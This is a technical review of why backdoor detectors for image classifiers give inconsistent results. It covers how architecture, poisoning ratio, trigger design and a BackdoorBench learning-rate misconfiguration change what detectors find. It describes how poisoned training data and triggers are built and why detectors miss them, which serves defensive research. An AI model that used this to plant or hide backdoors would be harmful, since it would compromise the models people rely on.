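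MNTD trains a classifier on thousands of small example networks, some of them backdoored, to recognise backdoors from a network's outputs. Qiu and colleagues applied it to 40 VGG11 networks, half of them backdoored, and got an AUROC of 0.43. When they trained the clean networks for 100 epochs instead of 50, the AUROC fell to 0.13, meaning MNTD usually gave clean networks higher suspicion scores than backdoored ones. Longer training also lowered the AUROC on the original small architecture, from 0.96 to 0.50 when the clean networks were trained for eight epochs instead of four. MNTD's scores seem to depend on how thoroughly a network has been trained, so the longer training of the VGG11 networks, rather than their architecture, could explain much of the failure.

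### Attention instead of convolution

In *We must protect the Transformers*, Raj, Roy and colleagues rewrote Neural Cleanse in PyTorch and tested it on six networks. Two were purely convolutional, a six-layer network and a ResNet-18. Two others, ViT and DeiT (a ViT variant that needs less training), rely on attention. Raj and colleagues classify the last two, the Compact Transformer and ConViT, as hybrids of the two designs. The backdoors worked on all six networks, with attack success rates between 96.5% and 99.3%.

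Raj and colleagues also tested how good the reconstructed triggers were. They retrained each backdoored network on images that carried the reconstructed trigger but kept their correct labels, so that the network would unlearn the backdoor. They then compared the results with those from retraining on the true trigger in the same way.

| Network | Anomaly index, GTSRB | Anomaly index, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy after repair with reconstructed trigger, GTSRB | Accuracy after repair with true trigger, GTSRB |
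|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 2.89 | 2.17 | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 2.18 | 3.09 | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Compact Transformer | 2.45 | 2.75 | 74.0% | 95.0% |
| ConViT | 2.21 | 2.21 | 91.3% | 97.2% |
| ViT | Wrong class | 1.71 | 87.1% | 96.0% |
| DeiT | Wrong class | 1.31 | 85.3% | 94.0% |

On ViT and DeiT, the detection step fails in two ways. On CIFAR-10, the index stays below 2, so the detector classifies the networks as clean. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse picks the wrong target class because another class has a mask of nearly the same size. For ViT, the two masks had norms of 0.81 and 0.819. A team might still count such a case as a success if it checks only whether the detector flags the network, and not whether it picks the right class.

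The reconstructed trigger is poor on more networks than these two. The Compact Transformer's anomaly index is well above the detection threshold on both datasets, but its accuracy after repair is 21 points lower with the reconstructed trigger than with the true one. Neural Cleanse can evidently find the target class with a trigger that differs considerably from the attacker's. Raj and colleagues found further evidence of this when they compared the 100 neurons that each trigger activates most. At the end of the search, the true and reconstructed triggers shared 59 of these neurons in the six-layer network and 45 in ResNet-18, but only 14 to 24 in the four networks with attention.

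Raj and colleagues suspect that the patches are the cause, since a transformer processes an image patch by patch while Neural Cleanse searches pixel by pixel. They found that the reconstructed trigger was closer to the true one for the convolutional network than for ViT (a distance of 0.014 against 0.023), which confirms that the trigger is worse on ViT but doesn't show that patches are the reason. They also observed that the search progressed more slowly on networks with attention. A longer search might therefore close part of the gap, and that part would then be due to the search length rather than the architecture.

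The study is a self-described work in progress, and some of its indices are close to the threshold of 2. The index for ResNet-18 on GTSRB is 2.18, which could easily fall below the threshold in another training run. The abstract lists ConViT as a pure attention network, which contradicts the methods section. If the abstract is right, Neural Cleanse did detect a backdoor in one such network on both datasets.

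*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports, citing a public leaderboard, that defenses that work well on convolutional networks are much less effective on vision transformers (ViTs). In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested existing sample detectors on transformers. One of them, Scale-Up, multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and flags the image if the prediction stays the same. On CLIP, a model that relates images to text, it flagged 92% of the images with a trigger but also 65% of the clean ones. Since 5% of the test images carried a trigger, about 93% of the images it flagged were clean.

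Huang and colleagues used attacks designed for transformers, so these results do not isolate the effect of the architecture. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024), Pal, Yao and colleagues applied Scale-Up's score to an ordinary BadNets attack with a 10% poisoning ratio. They also tested their own detector, which first restricts the image to the region where the trigger probably is.

| Dataset | Scale-Up's score, ResNet-18 | Scale-Up's score, ViT | Pal and colleagues' detector, ResNet-18 | Pal and colleagues' detector, ViT |
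|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet200 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Scale-Up's AUROC rose on one dataset and fell on two, while the newer detector's did not fall. Both detectors use only the network's predictions, so neither calculation depends on how the network represents an image internally. The ViT's pretraining may also have helped.

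Both studies tested Scale-Up on small vision transformers using Tiny ImageNet. Pal and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 against BadNets, while Huang and colleagues measured 0.74 against TrojViT, an attack built for transformers. The difference in attacks probably explains much of this gap, though the tests also differ in other ways.

Huang and colleagues' own detector makes the dependence on architecture explicit. A transformer layer has several attention heads, which each weight the patches in their own way. On a clean image, different heads focus on different places, but a conspicuous trigger draws nearly all of them to the same spot. If $a^{(\ell,h)}$ is the distribution of attention over the patches for head $h$ of $H$ in layer $\ell$, the detector computes

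$$S = \max_{\ell}\; \frac{1}{\binom{H}{2}} \sum_{h<h'} \cos\big(a^{(\ell,h)}, a^{(\ell,h')}\big),$$

the average similarity between pairs of heads in the layer where it is highest. A second score measures how unevenly the heads concentrate their attention, which helps with faint triggers spread over the whole image. The detector flags an image if either score is more than three standard deviations above its average on a small clean set. Against an attack on CLIP, it had a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0.17%. Nobody can run it on a ResNet, which has no attention heads.

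### Whether ResNet-18 is an easy case

Abad and colleagues compared architectures in a case study of three model detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Besides Neural Cleanse, they used Unicorn, which searches for more kinds of trigger, and BAN, which disturbs the network's neurons to expose a backdoor. They could not run Unicorn on MNIST's greyscale images without modifying it, so the number of colour channels can determine whether a replication is possible.

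On average, the detectors did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on other architectures. This fits the worry that researchers tune their detectors to ResNets, the most common networks in the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed. The evidence is thin, though, because Abad and colleagues poisoned only ten networks. They also describe the test only for poisoned networks, so a detector that flags networks too readily, as Neural Cleanse did on GTSRB, would do well in it.

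The architecture also affects how well the attack works. In the wider experiments by Abad and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the Blended attack had an average ASR of 37% on VGG-19, 51% on ResNet-18 and 99% on a ViT before any defense. For Narcissus, the figures were 61%, 84% and 47%. A detector that finds nothing in a VGG-19 may therefore have missed a backdoor that hardly works. BadNets allows a fairer comparison because its ASR was at least 97% on every architecture. Abad and colleagues report that the detectors found successful BadNets attacks across different networks, so architecture seems to matter less, at least for this simple attack, than the results of Qiu and colleagues suggest.

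### Whether the original authors claimed more

When a detector fails on a new architecture, its authors can reply that they tested it on one family of networks and made no claims about others. This is clearly true of *DetectViT*, whose title restricts the method to vision transformers. The reply is less convincing for Neural Cleanse. According to Raj and colleagues' summary of its assumptions, the defender needs a trained network, some clean images and enough computing power. These requirements do not exclude deep networks or networks with two classes. Qiu and colleagues deliberately stayed within the stated assumptions, so a user who had checked those assumptions would have expected the detector to work.

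This is a fair criticism of how Wang and colleagues described the scope of their method, but it does not cast doubt on their figures. Neural Cleanse could have caught all six backdoored networks in the original tests and still fail on a ResNeXt152. The two-class proof is a stronger objection than the results on deep networks because it applies to anyone who uses the same outlier test, however carefully they train their networks. But it also concerns a case that the original experiments did not cover.

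Abad and colleagues found that most papers test one to three types of network, and they suspect that some defenses exploit peculiarities of particular architectures, such as the residual blocks in ResNets. If a detector works only because of such a peculiarity, the network is part of the method, and the authors should specify the exact variant as carefully as the threshold. Otherwise, another team could replace a ResNet-18 with a PreActResNet, believe it had followed the recommendation, and report a failed replication.

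## How the share of poisoned data changes what a detector finds

If one team poisons 50 images and another poisons 5,000, the detection task can be very different even when both train the same network. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures compare the images within a class, so they can fail when the class contains either too little poison or too much.

### What the ratio is a share of

Suppose a training set has $N$ images, of which $n_t$ belong to the target class. The attacker takes $n_p$ images from other classes, adds the trigger and relabels them. The size of this attack can be expressed as any of three percentages:

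$$\frac{n_p}{N}, \qquad \frac{n_p}{n_t}, \qquad \frac{n_p}{n_t+n_p} .$$

They give the poisoned images as a share of the whole training set, relative to the target class before poisoning, and as a share of the target class after poisoning. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, divide by the whole training set, as do Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. A detector that works class by class depends on the share after poisoning. If $p$ is the share of the whole set and there are $K$ classes of equal size, the share of the target class after poisoning is

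$$q = \frac{Kp}{1+Kp} .$$

For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images in each of ten classes, this gives:

| Share of whole training set | Poisoned images | Relative to target class before poisoning | Share of target class after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 10% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 50% | 33.3% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100% | 50.0% |

A reported poisoning rate of 10% could therefore mean 500 poisoned images or 5,000. The share of poison in the target class also depends on the number of classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, poisoning 10% of the whole set makes the target class 95% poison.

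Activation Clustering compares the sizes of two parts of a class that already contains the poison, so the share that matters is the one after poisoning. The paper's MNIST experiments relabelled poisoned digits as the next digit up. Every class was therefore a target, and 10% poison in the whole set was also about 10% in each class. If a replication copies the 10% but uses a single target class, about half of that class is poison.

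In Spectral Signatures, Tran and colleagues use a count of poisoned images to set how many images to delete, but their guarantee uses the poisoned fraction of the class, measured after the poison is added. Their 250 poisoned images equal about 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, 5% of the target class before poisoning and 4.8% of it afterward.

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images come from the target class, so the class does not grow. On CIFAR-10, such an attack can poison at most 10% of the training set, because each class holds 10% of the images. Yuan and colleagues poison 10% of the set in dirty-label attacks and 5% in clean-label ones, which makes about half of the target class poisoned in both cases.

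Papers can also differ in which images they count as poisoned. Yang and colleagues test an attack in which some triggered images keep their correct labels, so that the trigger works only on images from classes the attacker chose. They report the two groups separately. They kept the mislabelled images at 0.1% of the training set and raised the correctly labelled ones from zero to 0.3%. Their detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 46%, although the ASR stayed between 87% and 94%. A paper that counted only the mislabelled images would give the same ratio of 0.1% for all these attacks.

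### When the smaller cluster is not the poison

The simplest way to use Activation Clustering is to split a class in two and treat the smaller cluster as poison. If k-means separates the clean and poisoned images perfectly, this rule picks the right cluster at a poisoning ratio of 1%, where the target class contains 500 poisoned and 5,000 clean images. At 5%, the poisoned cluster is still the smaller one, but the split is 67 to 33, and a clean class can split 70 to 30. A size cut-off that avoids flagging those clean classes would therefore miss the poison as well.

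At 10%, both clusters have 5,000 images, so a single misplaced image can decide which one the rule flags. If the attacker picks the images at random from all ten classes, about 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images come from the target class, which leaves only about 4,500 clean images there. Even with perfect clustering, the rule then flags all of these clean images and none of the poisoned ones, so the TPR is 0% and the FPR over the whole training set is 10%.

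Exclusionary reclassification avoids this problem in principle because it ignores cluster sizes. But a team that replaces it with a size comparison to save time may not notice the difference until it tests a high share of poisoned data.

At low ratios, the clustering itself becomes the problem. K-means looks for the split that most reduces the squared distances between the points and their cluster centres. If the two groups' centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart, separating them reduces the total by

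$$\frac{n_p\, n_t}{n_p+n_t}\,\Delta^2 .$$

Separating the poisoned images from the clean ones reduces the within-cluster sum of squares by about $455\,\Delta^2$ for 500 poisoned images but only $50\,\Delta^2$ for 50. At a ratio of 0.1%, the poisoned images would have to be three times as far from the clean ones as at 1% for the same reduction. Otherwise k-means may reduce the sum more by splitting the clean images along a natural difference, such as birds in flight and birds on the ground.

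In tests on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues found that Activation Clustering detected almost no poison at a ratio of 0.5% and none in most single-target attacks at 10%. Their own detector, which compares gradients instead of activations, still had a true positive rate of around 90% under most attacks at 0.5%. The poisoned images were therefore still detectable at that ratio, though not necessarily from the activations that Activation Clustering uses.

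### Removing a preset number of images

Spectral Signatures has a similar problem in its ranking, which depends on each image's squared distance from the class average along the direction $v$. If $v$ points from the clean group to the poisoned one, the average lies a fraction $q$ of the way along. The poisoned images are then about $(1-q)\Delta$ away from it and the clean images about $q\Delta$. Ignoring the spread within each group, the ratio of their scores is

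$$\frac{\tau_{\text{poisoned}}}{\tau_{\text{clean}}} = \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^2 .$$

In the CIFAR-10 example, a poisoned image's score is 100 times a clean image's at a poisoning ratio of 1%, 4 times at 5% and equal to it at 10%. Once more than half of the class is poisoned, the clean images get the higher scores and the method deletes them first. Adding poison makes the direction between the two groups easier to find, as the guarantee of Tran and colleagues suggests, but makes the ranking along that direction less useful.

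The number of deletions matters as well. If a defender expects at most 10% of a class to be poisoned and, with the usual factor of 1.5, always deletes 15% of it, even a perfect ranking gives these results for the target class:

| Share of whole training set | Images deleted | Poisoned images left | Clean images deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 758 | 0 | 708 |
| 1% | 825 | 0 | 325 |
| 5% | 1,125 | 1,375 | 0 |
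| 10% | 1,500 | 3,500 | 0 |

At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, far more poisoned images remain after filtering than the 250 that Tran and colleagues used to install backdoors, so a network retrained on the filtered data would probably learn the backdoor again.

This seems to have happened in the tests of Yuan and colleagues. For the Blended attack at a ratio of 10%, they report that Spectral Signatures had a TPR of 28.04% and an FPR of 0.05%. With 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images, it would have deleted about 1,402 poisoned and 22 clean images. The total is almost exactly 15% of 9,500, the size of the target class if the poisoned images come from all ten classes. If deletions were limited to that 15%, no ranking could have achieved a TPR above 28.5%. Although the TPR was low, about 98% of the images the method deleted were poisoned.

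In the same experiment with LF, an attack whose trigger is a smooth pattern over the whole image, the rates imply that the detector deleted 2 poisoned and about 1,420 clean images. Here the ranking did fail. The formula predicts an inverted ranking for a class that is slightly more than half poison, but it cannot explain why the ranking was not also inverted for Blended. The formula ignores the spread within each group, which probably matters a great deal when the two groups are almost equal in size.

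The published rates also suggest that the scope of the filter changed between experiments. In the single-target tests, the number of deletions is consistent with removing 15% of the target class alone. In the tests with five target classes, it is consistent with removing 15% of the whole training set, and the FPR for Blended rises from 0.05% to 15.01%. Most of this increase comes from filtering more classes, so it is weak evidence that attacks with several targets are harder to detect.

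### Two tests of Activation Clustering on BadNets

Two recent papers show how hard it can be to attribute a difference in results to the share of poisoned data. Both report results for Activation Clustering against a BadNets attack, with the same dataset and network architecture. Yuan and colleagues report that it found no poisoned images, while Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, report that it found nearly all of them.

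| | Yuan and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.00% | 97.8% |
| FPR | 0.00% | 2.8% |
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, classes of equal size |
| Network | PreAct-ResNet18 | PreAct-ResNet18 |
| Ratio, whole training set | 10% | Not given with this result; 0.3% in other BadNets tests |
| ASR | 93.8% | Above 90% |
| Trigger | BadNets patch | Chessboard pattern |
| Training | 100 epochs, SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 100 epochs, Adam, learning rate 0.0005 |
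| Rule for flagging a cluster | Not given with this result | Not given with this result |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the high ratio caused the failure, and their other results partly support this. When they spread the poison over five target classes, with the same architecture and apparently the same ratio of 10%, the TPR for BadNets rose to 97.5% and the FPR was 0.7%. Each target class then contained about 1,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, so 17% of its images were poisoned instead of roughly half.

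But this experiment also changed the source of the poison, so that all the poisoned images in a target class came from the same original class, which may have made them easier to cluster. In a further test, where every class was a target and about 10% of each was poisoned, the TPR was only 29%. That attack used the same relabelling scheme as the original MNIST experiments, in which the clusters were almost perfect. A moderate share of poison in the class is evidently not enough to make the detector work on CIFAR-10.

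The decision rule is probably part of the explanation. A detector that always treats the smaller cluster as poison must flag some images in every class. Yuan and colleagues' FPR of 0.00% means that their detector flagged at most two of the 45,000 clean images, so they must have used a rule that can also flag nothing in a class. The same goes for Lin and colleagues, whose FPR would probably have been 30% or more, not 2.8%, if they had removed the smaller cluster from every class.

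A cut-off based on cluster size would fit the results of Yuan and colleagues well, because a class that splits into two equal halves looks like a clean one. They also found that clean and poisoned images in the target class were clearly separated, with a silhouette score of 0.53 in the best layer, far above the cut-off of 0.10 to 0.15 that Chen and colleagues suggest. However, Activation Clustering reads only the last hidden layer, where the separation may have been weaker. SCAn, another detector that uses activations, caught 96% of the poisoned images in the same attack. Activation Clustering may therefore have grouped the images well but used a bad rule to choose between the clusters.

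If Lin and colleagues used a ratio of a few percent, that would explain most of the gap. If they used 0.3%, as in their other BadNets tests, only 150 images were poisoned, or 2.9% of the target class. In that case, Activation Clustering succeeded at a lower ratio than the 0.5% at which Yuan and colleagues found it nearly useless, and the ratio alone cannot explain both results. The trigger could matter. Lin and colleagues use a chessboard pattern and call the attack BadNets, whereas Yang and colleagues list the chessboard and BadNets as separate attacks. The optimiser could matter too, since it affects how the network arranges its activations. Lin and colleagues say they used official code where available and the settings recommended in the original papers, but the Activation Clustering paper offers three decision rules, so this doesn't identify the one they chose.

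The published figures therefore cannot show which paper describes Activation Clustering more accurately. A direct test would run both versions of the detector on the same networks, with 0.3%, 1% and 10% of the data poisoned, and save the clusters before applying any rule to them.

Lin and colleagues also tested classes of unequal size by shrinking nine classes and using the remaining large one as the target. The TPR of Activation Clustering on BadNets fell from 97.8% with equal classes to 56.1% when the largest class was twice the size of the others, and to zero when it was 200 times their size. They attribute the drop mainly to the detector's reliance on statistics that the large class dominates.

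The share of poison in the target class may also have fallen. If the target class keeps its 5,000 images and the other nine have 25 each, the whole training set has 5,225 images. Poisoning 0.3% of the training set then means 16 poisoned images, which make up 0.3% of the target class. With equal classes, the same ratio would make up 2.9% of it. A team that kept the ratio constant to isolate the effect of imbalance would also have cut the poisoned share of the target class to about a tenth of what it was with equal classes.

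### Model detectors at low ratios

A model detector never sees the training set, so the ratio can affect it only through the trained network. Yang and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified classifier that computes a score for each class from a list of weights. For a clean class $k$, the weights $w_k$ are a combination of the clean training images. For the target class $t$, they include an extra term for the trigger:

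$$w_t = w_t^{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b ,$$

where $b$ is an image with the trigger and $\alpha$ is its weight. A detector that searches for the input with the highest score in each class will notice the target class if the extra term makes its maximum unusually high. With little poison, $\alpha$ may be small, and a clean class with very distinctive features can reach the same maximum. The backdoor can still work, because the trigger has to change only the prediction, while the detector needs the target class to stand out from all the others.

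Yang and colleagues' remedy, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), penalises the search for using a class's ordinary features. In the simplified classifier, this reduces the maximum to zero for every clean class but leaves part of the trigger's contribution in the target class. Because CSO is added to existing detectors, they also had to test those detectors without it. They deliberately used the lowest poisoning ratio at which each attack still worked well.

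At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, BadNets still had an attack success rate of 99.9% on CIFAR-10, but two detectors did much worse than published. According to Yang and colleagues, the Unicorn paper reported a detection accuracy of 95% at a ratio of 5%, but the accuracy fell to 54% at 0.1%. The accuracy of BTI-DBF, which separates the features of ordinary images from those of the trigger before reconstructing the trigger, fell from 100% to 72%.

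These figures come from ten backdoored networks, with five runs of the detector on each. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop in Unicorn's accuracy, because if its true rate were 95%, it would catch six or fewer of ten networks only about one time in a thousand. But the poisoning ratio was not the only thing that changed. Yang and colleagues also trained their own networks, and they did not retest either detector on BadNets at 5%.

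Yang and colleagues found that the original version of BTI-DBF flags every network, so they added a threshold. At the setting that gave 72% accuracy on backdoored networks, it still flagged all the clean ones. They counted a detection as correct only if the detector also named the right target class, so the 72% mostly measures how often it picked the right class. With a stricter threshold, it correctly passed 40% of the clean runs, but its accuracy on the backdoored networks fell to 12%. Unicorn also flagged clean networks in 48% of runs.

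Better evidence for an effect of the ratio comes from the appendix, where the same team tested MMBD at two ratios. This detector looks for the input that a network assigns to a class with the largest margin over all other classes. Yang and colleagues raised the ratio to 10% for four attacks and ran MMBD with and without CSO:

| Attack | Lower ratio | MMBD, lower ratio | MMBD, 10% | MMBD with CSO, lower ratio | MMBD with CSO, 10% |
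|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
| Input-aware | 5% | 76% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 30% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
| Bpp | 1% | 0% | 66% | 36% | 88% |

Every detection rate was higher at 10% poisoning than at 1%. The clearest case is Bpp, an attack that reduces the number of colour levels in an image. Its attack success rate was already 99.6% at 1%, so the higher detection rate at 10% can't simply be due to the backdoor working better. The 10% ratio stated for the label-consistent attack is puzzling. This is a clean-label attack, which poisons only images from the target class, and that class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10. Every image in it would therefore have to be poisoned, unless Yang and colleagues used a different denominator.

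They write that all methods generally do better at higher poisoning ratios, but the appendix tests only MMBD and its CSO version, so it supports their explanation for the drops in Unicorn and BTI-DBF only indirectly. Their main results also show that a low ratio affects some detectors more than others. On the BadNets networks with 0.1% poisoned data, Neural Cleanse had an accuracy of 90%, while PT-RED, which searches for a small change to add to the whole image, had 0%. BadNets uses a small patch, which is what Neural Cleanse looks for.

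A detector can fail even at a high poisoning ratio. Qiu and colleagues found that ABS, the detector that stimulates individual neurons, failed at a ratio of about 11%, which is within the range researchers commonly use. If a replication of ABS fails at 0.1%, raising the ratio could make the result worse instead of restoring the published one.

### Why benchmarks disagree about the ratio

Larger comparisons disagree on how much the share of poisoned data matters. BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defenses with common settings, found that it affected how well defenses worked. A 2024 evaluation built on BackdoorBench found that it had little effect on most mitigation methods, which try to remove a backdoor rather than just detect it.

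Studies that share code can still reach different conclusions if they include different methods, attacks or poisoning ratios. Averaging across attacks can also hide the effect of the ratio, because the average may hardly change if a higher ratio makes one attack easier to remove and another harder. The choice of measure can hide the effect too. Mitigation studies usually report the attack success rate after the repair, which can be close to zero at every ratio if the repair is strong enough.

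The 2024 result would in any case be weak evidence that the ratio does not matter for detectors. A method that repairs a network by training it further on clean images does not have to find the poisoned ones. It therefore has no cluster sizes to compare and no preset number of images to delete. Yuan and colleagues, who took their attack settings from BackdoorBench, found that the ratio markedly affected most of the detectors they tested. For example, SCAn caught an average of 73% of the poisoned images across their CIFAR-10 attacks, most of which used a ratio of 10%. At 1%, it identified the target class in fewer than 20% of cases.

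## How the attack was built and trained

Two teams can each test a detector on a BadNets attack that poisons 1% of CIFAR-10 but use very different victim models. An attack's name identifies only a general idea, such as a small patch combined with a wrong label. Each team still chooses the trigger's size, position and opacity, the classes that supply the poisoned images, and how to train the network.

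Trigger size directly affects Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small trigger. An opaque 4 by 4 pixel patch has a mask norm of 16, and an 8 by 8 patch has a norm of 64. In the sample output from the Neural Cleanse repository, the median norm was 64.47. On that network, the smaller patch would stand out but the larger one would not, unless the search found a shortcut smaller than the true trigger. Opacity also affects the norm, so a pattern that covers a whole 32 by 32 image at 20% opacity has a norm of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205.

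STRIP's results depend more on which source classes the trigger works on. A team could use the name BadNets for a trigger that works on any image or for one that works only on images of trucks, and STRIP appears ineffective against the second kind.

Augmentation can remove some or all of the trigger from a poisoned image. Training code for CIFAR-10 commonly pads each image by four pixels on every side and then cuts out a random 32 by 32 window, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 possible windows. A 3 by 3 patch in the bottom right corner is fully inside 25 of them and fully outside 32. If the attack code stamps the trigger before this step, about 40% of the poisoned images have no trigger in any given epoch, although the nominal poisoning ratio is unchanged.

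### Changing one part of the setup

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021; preprint 2020) was an early demonstration that such details can determine whether an attack works. The researchers rebuilt the original tests of four poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10 and changed one component at a time. Two of the four are backdoor attacks. The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues uses 500 poisoned images. The hidden-trigger attack uses 800, none of which contains a visible patch. The attacker distorts these images slightly so that the network represents them much as it represents images with the trigger.

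Each figure below is the share of trials, usually 100, in which the network classified one triggered test image as the attacker's class. This is not quite the attack success rate (ASR) of a single network, because each trial draws new images and classes.

| Setup | Clean-label attack | Hidden-trigger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup, rebuilt | 86% (3 by 3 patch) | 69% (8 by 8 patch) |
| Input normalisation and augmentation | 1% | 11% |
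| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% | 18% |
| Fainter distortion of the poisoned images | 10% | 59% |
| Network pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 2% | 25% |
| 3 by 3 patch | 86% (unchanged) | 20% |
| 5 by 5 patch | 97% | 33% |
| 8 by 8 patch | 100% | 69% (unchanged) |
| The other attack's patch, resized to fit | 2% | 51% |

Augmentation did the most damage to both attacks. The hidden-trigger setup already included normalisation, so augmentation alone seems to explain that attack's fall from 69% to 11%. The loss of corner patches can't explain this fall, because the poisoned images contain no patch. It may partly explain the damage to the clean-label attack, but Schwarzschild and colleagues added normalisation to that setup at the same time as augmentation.

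In the last row, changing the patch's pixel values but not its size or position cut the clean-label attack's success rate from 86% to 2%. A team that has only the description "a 3 by 3 patch in the lower right corner" and draws its own could end up with a backdoor that hardly ever works.

Replicators who train on part of the data to save computing time can end up with a much weaker attack, even if they keep the same poisoning ratio. With 1% of the data poisoned, the clean-label attack succeeded in 4% of trials on a training set of 20,000 images and in 92% on the full 50,000.

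Schwarzschild and colleagues' results concern whether the victim model has a backdoor to find; they did not run any detectors. If a detector's developers tested it on the original clean-label setup and a second team repeated the test with ordinary augmentation, most of the second team's networks might not respond to the trigger.

### A learning rate that never falls

Sometimes the difference is a single setting in a configuration file that thousands of experiments share. In the preprint *TARE* (October 2026), Xu, Xu and Zhu found such a setting in BackdoorBench. It concerns the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. Training usually begins with large steps and ends with small ones so that the weights can settle.

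BackdoorBench trains most victims for 100 epochs on a cosine schedule. With a starting rate of 0.01, the learning rate in epoch $e$ is

$$\eta_e = \frac{0.01}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi e}{100}\right),$$

which falls to 0.005 by epoch 50 and to about 0.0002 by epoch 90. For three of its sixteen attacks, WaNet, BPP (the attack that reduces the number of colour levels) and Input-Aware, the configuration replaces this with a schedule that lowers the rate in steps at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. Training stops at epoch 100, so the first drop never takes effect and the rate stays at 0.01 throughout. In the code that the attacks' own authors released, these steps fall inside runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench shortened the runs but kept the steps.

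As a result, the victim models are undertrained. On BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, these three attacks have the least accurate victims in 30 of 31 combinations of CIFAR dataset, network and poisoning ratio (up to 5%). Low starting accuracy makes any defense that retrains the network look better than it is, because the extra training raises accuracy whether or not there is a backdoor to remove.

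To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues trained WaNet and BadNets victims on CIFAR-10 with both the cosine schedule and the constant rate, and changed nothing else. For every victim they also trained a "twin", a practically clean network with the same recipe and random seed. BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning ratio of zero, so they poisoned ten of each twin's 50,000 training images and counted a twin as clean only if its ASR was below 5%.

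They then applied three defenses to the twins. Fine-tuning trains the network further on clean images. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images barely activate, then fine-tunes the network. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network and trains the original to imitate it. The table gives the change in the twins' accuracy in percentage points, averaged over eleven seeds.

| Attack configuration | Learning rate | Accuracy before defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
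|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | Constant | 91.50% | +1.99 | +1.68 | +1.85 |
| WaNet, changed | Cosine | 94.18% | −0.51 | −0.86 | −0.99 |
| BadNets, as supplied | Cosine | 93.71% | −0.13 | −1.05 | −0.33 |
| BadNets, changed | Constant | 91.09% | +2.29 | +1.95 | +2.00 |

The defenses improve the accuracy of a network that has no backdoor if it was trained with a constant learning rate, but slightly reduce it if it was trained with a cosine schedule. The direction of the change followed the schedule rather than the attack in 131 of the 132 combinations of configuration, seed and defense. Adding the changes to the starting accuracies puts all four kinds of network between 93.4% and 93.7% after fine-tuning, so the apparent loss or gain depends almost entirely on the starting accuracy.

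The experiment isolates the cause well, because only one setting changes and the effect reverses in both directions. Xu and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the new combinations, but they hosted the file themselves and no outside registry confirms its date. The effect reappeared for fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and on VGG19. They also produced it deliberately in a second toolkit, BackdoorBox, which normally trains WaNet for 200 epochs with a learning rate that does fall. Cutting that run to 100 epochs without moving the learning-rate steps lowered the twins' accuracy by 8.61 points. Two researchers who download "WaNet" from these toolkits therefore start with different victim models, even if both keep the default settings.

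The effect on published work seems to have been limited. Xu and colleagues found 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench and fully read the 48 that propose defenses against backdoors already in a network. Thirteen of these reuse the benchmark's victims. Only two make a claim about accuracy that depends decisively on the three undertrained attacks:

- TSBD's authors report that their defense leaves average accuracy higher than before, at 91.70% against 91.34%. When Xu and colleagues reran its code on WaNet twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the constant rate but fell by 2.59 with the cosine schedule.
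- CGD's authors report an improvement of 3.4% on WaNet. On the twins, the defense gained 2.43 points with the constant rate and lost 0.41 with the cosine schedule.

One person classified the papers, so someone else might count differently. Undertraining hardly affects the rankings of defenses within one attack, since all the defenses start from the same victim model. BackdoorBench's 2022 paper disclosed the setting by listing the steps for WaNet and Input-Aware, but none of the 48 papers mentions that the victim models are undertrained.

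All of these figures measure how much accuracy is lost when backdoors are removed, not how often a detector finds them. It is a plausible inference that the schedule also affects detectors, since they take their measurements from the trained network. The schedule also changed how easily defenses could remove the backdoor. The three defenses brought the ASR of BadNets victims down to 5% or less in all 33 runs with the cosine schedule, but in only 15 of 33 with the constant rate. If a detector does worse on BackdoorBench's WaNet than on its BadNets, the difference could come from the trigger or from the schedule.

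The preprint contains a few detection results because Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if its detector flags it. In the BadNets experiment with BackdoorBench, the detector flagged 8 of 11 backdoored networks and 5 of their 11 clean twins. On networks that Xu and colleagues trained with their own BadNets code, it flagged all 14 backdoored networks and 4 of 14 twins. The two experiments also differed in the poisoning ratio (10% and 5%), the variant of ResNet-18 and the detector's code, so the attack's implementation is only one possible reason for the gap.

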